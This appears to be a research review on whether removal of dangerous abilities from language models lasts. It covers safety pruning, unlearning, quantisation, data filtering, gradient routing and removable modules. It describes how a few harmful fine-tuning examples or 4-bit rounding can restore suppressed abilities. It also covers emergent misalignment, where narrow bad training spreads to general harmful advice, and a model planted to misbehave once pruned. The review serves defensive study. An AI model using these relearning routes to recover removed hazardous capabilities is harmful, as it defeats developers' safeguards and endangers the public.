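| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.140 |

Pruning protected Llama more than it protected the Qwen models. After fine-tuning, the pruned Llama scored 88% lower than the intact one, and only slightly higher than the intact one had scored before fine-tuning. The pruned Qwen-14B scored 59% lower than the intact version, and the pruned Qwen-32B scored 32% lower.

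Orgad and colleagues write that harmless fine-tuning increased harm much less in the pruned models than in the intact ones. This isn't true of Qwen-32B, where the harm score rose by about the same amount in both versions. The pruned version still scored lower after fine-tuning, but only because it started lower, and its final score was higher than the intact model's had been before fine-tuning. If a developer pruned this model and then let customers fine-tune it, the result could therefore be less safe than the original.

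The harmful ability left after pruning explains some of these differences. The pruned Qwen-32B kept a lot of it, which harmless training could expose. The pruned Llama also kept much more than the pruned Qwen-14B, but its suppression survived fine-tuning best. Llama's advantage may come mostly from refusals that persist through fine-tuning, which would fit its tendency not to answer harmless financial questions after pruning.

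### Where a pruned concept goes

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where in a model a pruned ability returns. They used small models trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half, and retrained the models on the labelling task.

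Pruning reduced the labelling score of DistilBERT, a compact model for analysing text, from 0.937 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining for two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Before pruning, the neurons that responded most strongly to place names were concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier.

Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to similar words. One had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", while keeping some of its old role. Similarly, the second route in the toy network carried part of the signal before it had to carry all of it. Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between a neuron's old and new roles is not clear-cut.

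The models could have recovered by learning the labelling task again in the two extra passes, since they had originally learned it in just three passes through the same data. The ranking of neurons also seems unreliable in DistilGPT2, one of the other models. Removing the top-ranked half lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing a random half lowered a comparable model's score from 0.443 to 0.219. The study is better evidence that networks can relearn a task using other neurons than that the original information survived pruning.

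### Recovering facts without teaching them

An experimenter has to train the model on one set of facts and test it on another to distinguish recovery from new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this for unlearning. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If retraining also restored the remaining facts, the model must still have contained them.

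They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on material to keep, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Allowing a larger drop in accuracy often didn't help. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material.

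The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly and the retrained model answers 57%, which is 88% of the original score. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the retrained model has recovered 32 of the original 40 percentage points above chance, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden facts. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. The birthdays must still have been in the first half, which unlearning did not change. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

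Results differed for invented birthdays that a model had learned in ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate, and therefore accuracy, was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. A researcher who tested unlearning only on recently added facts would greatly overestimate how well it works.

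None of these methods uses pruning, and the test doesn't transfer easily to B-TAP. Deeb and Roger point out that the test works for separate facts but not for skills such as coding, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest. Writing harmful answers is also a skill, so the model could have both recovered the ability that remained and learned something new from the 30 examples, though it probably learned little from so few.

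### Why a few examples restore so much

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor that suppresses all the unwanted material. Training on any part of that material removes the inhibitor, and the rest comes back too.

Pruning may have a similar weakness, although it doesn't add an inhibitor in this sense. If it removes weights that different kinds of harmful answers share, fine-tuning that repairs them for one kind of harm should help to restore the others. Because the weights are shared, removing very few of them can suppress many kinds of harm, but a little training would also be enough to reverse the effect. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a pruned model only on malware and checking whether it also starts producing hate speech again.

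Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more mathematical explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used principal component analysis to split the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B into patterns, ranked by how much each varies across the text. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant patterns that account for most of the variation. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of this change, but much less of the change to minor patterns.

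Their theory approximates the share of a change that retraining reverses as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the pattern's variance, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose c × σ² is 0.5 for a dominant pattern. After five steps, retraining has reversed 1 − exp(−2.5), or about 92%, of the change. For a pattern with a hundredth of the variance, the figure is only 2.5%, and reaching 92% would take 500 steps. The theory treats the network as approximately linear, so these numbers are only illustrative.

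### Attempts to make forgetting last

Each explanation suggests a defence. Qian and colleagues try to create several inhibitors instead of one. They divide the material into three parts, A, B and C. They first train the model to unlearn A while retaining B and C, then to unlearn A and B while retaining C, and finally to unlearn all three. If an attacker later trains the model on C, that should remove the last inhibitor but leave the earlier ones that suppress A.

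Xiao and colleagues remove the dominant patterns before calculating the unlearning loss, to direct unlearning toward the minor ones. They get their best results by combining this with Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, which removes common patterns from the weight updates.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, prepare the model for retraining more directly. They adapt sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for settings where small changes to the weights make little difference. At each step, they estimate which small change would best undo the unlearning, then adjust the model so that it would still have forgotten the material after that change. In symbols, they choose weights θ to minimise

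max over small changes δ of [forget loss(θ + δ)] + λ × retain loss(θ)

The forget loss is low when the model has forgotten the unwanted material, the retain loss is low when the model still performs well on other material, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after retraining. Lower is better, and guessing would give about 25%. The studies used different models and attacks, so the rows are not a ranking.

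| Defence | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware training | Biology, retrained on 20 examples | 43% | 30% |
| Sharpness-aware training | Biology, retrained on 60 examples | 63% | 55% |
| Layered unlearning (with RMU) | Retrained on C, tested on A | 43% | 26% |
| Layered unlearning (with RMU) | Retrained on A, tested on C | 45% | 50% |
| Minor patterns, added to CIR | Cybersecurity, retrained on separate questions | 37% | 32% |
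| Minor patterns, added to CIR | Biology, retrained on separate questions | 30% | 26% |

Sharpness-aware training helps most against attacks that retrain the model on very few examples. Before retraining, the models scored 26% whether or not they had sharpness-aware training. Retraining on 60 examples removes most of the protection. The underlying unlearning method also reduces general ability, since these models scored 42% to 44% on the general exam MMLU, compared with about 57% for models unlearned with RMU. Xiao and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware training and found inconsistent benefits.

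Layered unlearning works well in only one direction, at least with RMU. An attacker with examples from A can recover C slightly better than after ordinary RMU. With another unlearning method, SimNPO, the protection was weaker but worked in both directions. Qian and colleagues also found a stronger attack, which trains the model on ordinary text about the subject instead of on questions. This attack raised accuracy on A after retraining on C from 26% to 36%, still below the 50% without layering.

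The last two rows are the most encouraging. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 58% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. After ordinary unlearning and retraining it scored 56%, so it had recovered almost all of its original accuracy. With CIR, the score after retraining was 37%, and targeting minor patterns as well reduced it to 32%, with almost no loss on MMLU. Targeting minor patterns without CIR lowered the score only to 52%, so CIR accounts for most of the improvement.

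All these figures depend on how hard the attacker tries. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After trying many training settings, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model.

None of the three defences in the table involves pruning, but sharpness-aware training suggests one way to combine it with them. Developers could prune a model, retrain a copy on harmful answers, find the weights that restored the ability and cut those as well. In the toy network, this would mean cutting the second route after it took over. Each round would probably weaken some ordinary abilities, since the backup routes in a real model also support other abilities, and the model might lose all its useful abilities before every route was cut.

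### When narrow training spreads

Pruning has held up better against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice recommended stealing to a user who was fed up with their husband.

Orgad and colleagues studied three narrow subjects: bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and collected its answers to 1,000 other prompts. They used B-TAP to find the weights behind those answers, cut those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

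To measure how far misalignment spread beyond the subject of the fine-tuning, the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in two formats, and had GPT-4o rate the answers. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was badly misaligned, coherent and unrelated to that subject. Pruning substantially reduced the rate of such answers in all three models and all three subjects. For example, after pruning, the model trained on bad medical advice suggested couples therapy instead of stealing.

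The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour, so pruning didn't work by stopping them from learning. When another judge rated how strongly answers showed the behaviour, the pruned models scored about as high as the unpruned ones, even on the 1,000 prompts that the researchers had used to choose which weights to prune.

Pruning weights chosen using one subject often reduced the spread from another, while pruning random weights had no such effect. This transfer between subjects matters because the researchers chose the amount of pruning that worked best for the same subject, which probably makes the same-subject results look better than they are. It also means that a developer might not need to predict exactly which bad data a model will encounter. However, targeted pruning sometimes damaged ordinary abilities, and Qwen-14B became significantly worse at coding after pruning based on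 extreme sports.

One cut can survive 5,000 examples of bad medical advice while 30 harmful answers can undo another, because the two training sets reward different behaviour. Each of the 30 answers directly rewards the ability that pruning removed. The medical examples reward only giving bad medical advice, and once the model can do that by some other route, training puts little pressure on the model to rebuild whatever made the behaviour spread.

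Suppose the training examples in the toy network use both routes, while unrelated questions use only the first. The original network gives unrelated questions an output of 3. After the cut and retraining, the first weight settles at 1.5, so the output for unrelated questions is only 1.5, even though the output for the training examples is back to 4. Training on the unrelated questions would bring their output back to 3.

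This kind of pruning could therefore protect against accidental misalignment, but probably not against someone who trains a model on broadly malicious data to make it malicious. Pruning for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than this kind did, so a developer worried about both problems would have to do both kinds of pruning.

### Open weights and hosted models

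These results make pruning a much less appealing defence against determined misuse of open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, and collecting 30 examples is not hard. Pruning still makes misuse harder for people who only know how to write prompts, and those who do fine-tune the model may get less useful answers. It could also protect people who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons, but developers would have to check each model, since this protection worked very well in Llama and hardly at all in Qwen-32B.

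The suppression is more likely to last in a model that users can reach only through an interface, because they cannot change its weights. Relearning then matters mainly if the company sells fine-tuning as a service or continues to train the model itself. Screening customers' data for harmful examples would help, but harmless data can also weaken the suppression. The company would therefore need to repeat the harm tests on each fine-tuned copy, including tests with refusal disabled, and could prune the copy again if its harm score had risen.

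## Does the suppression survive quantisation?

The suppression probably does mostly survive, but there seems to be no published test of a model pruned to suppress harmful answers and then quantised to 4 bits. Such a test matters because, with some unlearning methods, quantisation alone brings back much of what the model had supposedly forgotten, even when the user isn't trying to attack it.

### How rounding erases a small edit

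Quantisation software splits the weights into groups of, for example, 64 and chooses a step size for each group. A simple 4-bit scheme sets the step to the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7. If that value is 0.7, the step is 0.1. The scheme then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of the step, which gives each weight one of 15 values, from −7 to +7 steps.

The table shows an invented group of five weights after rounding.

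| Original weight | No edit | Third weight nudged to 0.34 | Fourth weight pruned | First weight pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| −0.17 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Suppose unlearning nudges the third weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so quantisation erases the edit. If the fourth weight is pruned, it stays at zero because zero is one of the allowed values. Pruning the first weight also changes how the others round. The largest weight is now 0.42, so the step shrinks to 0.06 and the remaining weights mostly round to values closer to the originals.

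A small nudge can survive if the weight is near a rounding boundary. For example, moving from 0.34 to 0.36 changes the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a nudge of 0.02 will push one in five across a boundary, and smaller nudges will push fewer.

Rounding to 8 bits is much less destructive. Dividing 0.7 by 127 gives a step of about 0.0055, so 0.32 and 0.34 end up four steps apart.

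### Forgotten text that came back

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured the effect of quantisation on two models with 7 billion weights each. One had learned a set of BBC news articles and the other the Harry Potter novels. The researchers made the models forget this text using gradient ascent or NPO, which treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. They used each method alone and with one of two ways of keeping the model useful. The first keeps training the model on text it should remember, and the second penalises it for predicting that text differently from the original model.

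With these protections, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
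| Gradient ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO alone | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| NPO, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. Rounding to 4 bits restored much of the suppressed text in three of the four models whose utility had been protected. Suppression by gradient ascent on its own appears to survive, but it had left the model useless, with a score of zero even on questions about material it was supposed to keep.

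Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the small size of the edits. Researchers use low learning rates for unlearning to avoid damaging the rest of the model. The rate here was 0.00001, and Meta's peak rate for training Llama 3 8B was 30 times higher. Most weights therefore stay close to their original values, so rounding turns the original and edited models into nearly the same quantised model.

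The utility scores support this. Gradient ascent with the penalty had reduced the model's score from 66.9 to 33.7 on questions about material it was meant to retain. After 4-bit quantisation, the score rose to 51.3, close to the original model's 4-bit score of 50.5, so rounding had undone the damage as well as the forgetting.

The 83% figure seems to compare each quantised model with the quantised original. Averaging the published scores for copying text and answering questions gives about 86% on that basis, but only about 62% relative to the full-precision original. The question scores also don't measure only memory of the novels, since a model that had never seen them still scored 28.9, compared with 59.4 for the original. The copying scores are more convincing, because a model can't reproduce long passages it has never seen.

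GPTQ and AWQ, more sophisticated quantisation methods that use sample text to reduce the effects of rounding, gave about the same results as plain rounding on the news articles. Quantisation also weakened the suppression from RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations. RMU's copying score on the novels rose from 14.2 to 50.5 at 4 bits.

### Making the edits large enough

The obvious remedy is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but restricted training to the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. When they combined this with NPO and training on text to keep, the copying score for the novels stayed at zero after 4-bit quantisation instead of rising to 66. The damage to the model's other abilities varied. With one version of gradient ascent, the model lost nearly all its accuracy on tests of truthfulness and factual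 recall, and the researchers describe the approach as very sensitive to its settings.

Later methods use the same principle. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger changes in selected layers and reports that more of the edited weights cross a rounding boundary. *QUAIL* (2026) adds a training loss designed to make forgetting persist across these boundaries. However, *TULIP* (2026) describes a narrowly targeted edit that withstands 8-bit quantisation but weakens at 4 bits, possibly because it is too localised.

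Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. This allows a higher learning rate. They merge the adapter into the model before quantising it. The clearest benefit was to utility, which in one case rose from 50.2 to 58.1 at 4 bits.

Abitante and colleagues also found that quantisation does not always cause catastrophic recovery after ordinary unlearning. On the same two collections of text, 4-bit quantisation never raised a memorisation score by more than 1.4 points. After gradient ascent with the penalty, the copying score for the novels stayed at zero, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw it rise from 13.0 to 75.6. Abitante and colleagues used a different model for the novels and chose their own training settings, either of which might explain the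 difference. Some of their models had also forgotten very little, which left little for quantisation to restore.

When the rounding takes place also matters. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods by rounding the adapters themselves, and notes that models behave differently if the adapter is merged in first. None of the models recovered the unlearned material at 8 bits, but those that had really forgotten it recovered strongly at 4 bits.

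The suppression from some newer methods largely survives quantisation. *RepSelect* (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B forget hazardous biology, and quantisation to 4 or 8 bits raised the probability of the right answers by at most 0.1 points. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantisation to 4 bits raised copying by only 4.7 points for news articles and not at all for novels, but it raised the score on questions about the news by 9.4 points.

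Two other methods redirect the model's internal values. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found that 4-bit quantisation left forgetting unchanged in Gemma-7B and strengthened it in Qwen2-7B. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes no weights, so there is no edit for rounding to erase. However, anyone running an open-weight model could leave the intervention out, just as they could leave out a safety prompt.

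### Pruning a model that is already quantised

Si and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on combining safety pruning with quantisation, but they pruned a model that was already quantised rather than quantising a pruned one. They applied their Wanda-based beam search to an 8-bit version of Mistral-7B. The table compares the results with those for the full-precision model.

| Mistral-7B | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility (out of 10) |
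|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, before → after pruning | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| 8 bits, before → after pruning | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |

Pruning works on the quantised model, although it left about three times as many unsafe answers as it did in the full-precision version. Si and colleagues ran a separate search for each version, so the difference doesn't show that quantisation undid the suppression. The rounding may have made the scores less accurate, or the search may have settled on a worse set of cuts.

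This experiment is relevant to developers who want to make an already quantised model safer. It doesn't show whether the suppression survives when a developer publishes a pruned model at full precision and users then quantise it. Even for that case, 8 bits would be an easy test, since ordinary unlearning usually survives 8-bit quantisation.

### Quantising a pruned model

Orgad and colleagues report no test of quantisation, so the only evidence for B-TAP is the arithmetic, which is mostly reassuring. Unlearning fails when rounding returns the edited weights to the values they would have had without the edit. Plain rounding can't restore a pruned weight, because it leaves zero at zero. AWQ rescales weights before rounding them, which doesn't change a zero either. GPTQ is less certain, since it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors, and this could move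 a pruned weight too far from zero to round back.

Changes in step size are unlikely to matter much. B-TAP cuts so few weights that at most one in about 1,600 groups of 64 weights contains a cut. Si and colleagues remove a tenth of the weights in each component they select, so nearly every group in those components contains several cuts. Because their ranking almost ignores a weight's size, the cuts should include the largest weight in about a tenth of those groups. Losing the largest weight gives the remaining weights in the group finer steps, which should make their values more accurate but not restore the cut weights.

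But a cut that survives quantisation makes no difference if rounding would have turned the weight into zero anyway. If B-TAP had pruned the weight of 0.04 in the worked example, the quantised group would be the same as in the intact model. If most of the chosen weights were that small, the quantised pruned model would behave much like the quantised original. This is unlikely, because B-TAP multiplies each weight by its gradient, which tends to favour larger weights. Researchers could easily check by counting how many of the chosen weights round to zero in the intact model.

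The greater risk is that quantisation weakens refusal, which accounts for part of the suppression. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation can make ordinary models answer harmful requests they had refused. If the same happened in the pruned Llama, its harm score with a forced opening could rise towards the much higher score it reached with refusal disabled. The pruned Qwen-14B should be safer, because it had lost more of the ability to produce harmful content.

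Compressing a pruned model by further pruning carries a similar risk. The original cuts would remain, but the new ones could remove weights that support refusal. When ordinary pruning removed the smallest 10% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, the model stopped refusing 9% of the harmful requests it had refused before. Removing 20% raised this to 14%. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that an attacker could prepare a model to behave well until someone prunes it to save space.

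Compression can also bring back unlearned text without returning any weight to its old value. In *TRACE* (2026), removing half of an unlearned model's weights with Wanda reduced its perplexity on the forgotten text from 16.1 to 5.1, meaning it predicted the text much better. Compression may have damaged whatever was suppressing the text more than it damaged the text's own representation. B-TAP doesn't add a suppressor of this kind, but the stronger refusal in pruned models could fail in the same way.

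Researchers could test this directly with little compute by quantising the intact and pruned versions of the same model to 4 bits with plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ, then comparing their harm scores with refusal working and with it disabled. They would need the quantised intact model for comparison because rounding can damage abilities as well as restore them. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) quantised 150 unlearned models to 4 bits and found that some measures of remaining knowledge fell in many of them. A low harm score in a quantised pruned model could therefore be due to the rounding rather than the pruning.

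## Can a model be trained so that dangerous parts come out cleanly?

Training can make broad topics cleanly removable from small models, and partly removable from large ones. Before training, a developer chooses which weights will hold a topic such as virology, rather than searching a finished model for weights to cut. Training steers what the model learns about the topic into those weights, and the developer deletes them at the end. In the best tests, the model then needed about as much text to relearn the topic as a model that had never seen it needed to learn it. These methods mostly remove knowledge of a subject, whereas B-TAP removes the ability to write harmful answers.

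### Leaving the text out

The standard for comparison is data filtering, or removing dangerous text before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the suspect documents in the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

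The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in a prompt, and they did well on questions about biothreats when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

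A filtered model may also be closer to the missing ability than it appears. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on whole games but excluded replies to check from the loss. One of these models often chose illegal moves that left its king in check. But among the legal replies, the move it ranked highest matched the one played in the game in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

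Once the replies counted again, the chess models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the tokens a new model would need, or 3% to 7.5% including a short warm-up. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens, so the models had a head start on this skill. The head start grew as they improved at the rest of the game. Marosi and Antal found a similar recovery for the programming language Rust in a 7-billion-weight model, and conclude that filtering only delays an ability. A more capable filtered model might therefore need far fewer than 300 million tokens to catch up.

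Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier in the biothreat study catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer has to choose between discarding a lot of harmless scientific text and letting some dangerous text through.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets a model train on all the text but controls which weights each piece of text can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried it on a 28-million-weight model that learned from children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland, and these stood in for dangerous material. The method has three steps:

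1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected tokens in the forest stories, update the new neurons normally, but shrink or even reverse the updates to the original weights in those layers.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

Filtering resisted relearning better than gradient routing when every forest story had a label, but gradient routing removed more when some labels were missing, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

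They also tried to isolate virology in a model with 700 million weights. They routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did not remove virology cleanly, because it raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Training on ordinary text for 32 steps reversed most of the general damage.

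Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model on two biology documents, which is a very weak attack. Its loss on biology remained 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. A rise of 0.18 makes each correct token about 17% less likely on average. The gap hardly changed when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, which shows that the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

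### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same weights

Cloud and colleagues call the method's advantage over filtering "absorption". Suppose a model needs two weights to add up to 4 to predict a word in virology text. One weight is set aside for virology, the other is ordinary, and both start at 0. Labelled virology text trains only the virology weight and raises it to 3.8. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology document, both weights can change, but the total is only 0.2 short, so each grows by 0.1. Deleting the virology weight leaves 0.1 of the 4 needed.

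Filtering removes the labelled text before training and uses no set-aside weight, so the unlabelled documents that slip through can train the ordinary weight all the way to 4. Absorption depends on the labelled text having an early effect. If the unlabelled text came first, the two weights would grow equally, and deleting the set-aside weight would leave half the ability behind.

Related material can also end up in the set-aside weights. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the running signal, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too. This spread helps when the labels miss some dangerous text, but it could also pull in harmless knowledge about a related subject, which the model would lose when the weights are deleted.

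### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every block, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 feed-forward neurons, depending on the model. They then treated three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as dangerous | All | Set-aside only |
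| Labelled as safe | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on safe text with the set-aside weights switched off teaches the rest of the model to work without them, which should reduce the damage when they are deleted. Shilov and colleagues also calculate every gradient normally and then discard the ones they don't want. The earlier method instead blocked the error signal partway through the network, which distorted the updates to other weights and still let dangerous text change some weights that the developer would keep.

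Researchers measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the ordinary weights by training models on English and Spanish stories and then removing the Spanish. In a 64-million-weight model, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model would train normally on all the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous chemistry is from ordinary chemistry.

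A more realistic test used a 254-million-weight model and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a higher figure means worse performance.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
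| Filtering out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out all four subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures are there because the filtered models were trained on other subjects with the computing saved. Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter, though far more than the narrow one. It also slowed learning in general by 5% (the paper gives 6% elsewhere).

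Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other text until it matched a model trained on everything. This took 92 million biology tokens after either masking or broad filtering, 85 million after narrow filtering, and only 13 million after unlearning with RMU. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need roughly two-thirds of that amount to reverse masking or filtering.

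Some of this resistance came from the masked model being slightly worse overall. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match its general ability, the masked model resisted about as long as the narrowly filtered one. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, so some of the removal was probably superficial. All these results are based on loss because the models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test.

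### One model with several removable parts

A developer could also keep the set-aside weights for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and delete them only from the public version. The strict masking above doesn't suit this use, because the full model learns biology poorly even before deletion (an 85% shortfall on the same scale). Looser masking reduced the shortfall before deletion to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%.

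In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several topics by training an 800-million-weight model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting different modules gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, with about a fifth of the training compute.

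With half the labels missing, the model's loss on deleted topics matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% of the way through for filtering. Even the lower figure is as high as 60% partly because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is general English.

When the labels were complete, Roland and colleagues got about the same results with a simpler approach: training a model only on safe text, then adding a small adapter for each dangerous topic. The modules' main advantages were that they still worked when labels were missing and when several were switched on together.

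The study tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found that removal became more effective with size. However, it gave the attacker about half a million tokens at every size, even though the larger models had trained on much more text. The attack was therefore relatively weaker against larger models, which could explain part of the apparent gain in resistance. The study also didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

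In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-weight model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles so that they could remove knowledge one article at a time. In each layer, every article used 500 shared neurons plus its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's selection removed facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained. This suits copyright or privacy requests better than weapons knowledge, which many documents may repeat. To remove that knowledge, developers would have to group those documents under one label, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books.

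### Removable experts

Those methods all require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved hazardous knowledge around within mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. Each feed-forward layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

In each layer, the researchers copied the eight experts that hazardous text activated most, relative to ordinary text, and weakened the originals. As training continued, hazardous text could change only the copies, ordinary text was processed without them, and the router learned to send hazardous tokens to them. Finally, the researchers deleted the copies and applied RMU lightly to suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge.

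The largest model with a stated size was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion weights, seven times as many as the largest model in the module experiments. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | Experts removed | Experts removed, after fine-tuning | RMU alone, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
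| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |

The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without life-science material. The big apparent improvement in durability comes from a comparison that favours the new method. Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't get those experts, and their fine-tuning would change the weights that remain. The result is useful for a developer who wants to keep training a model before release, but it doesn't show that the released model resists relearning.

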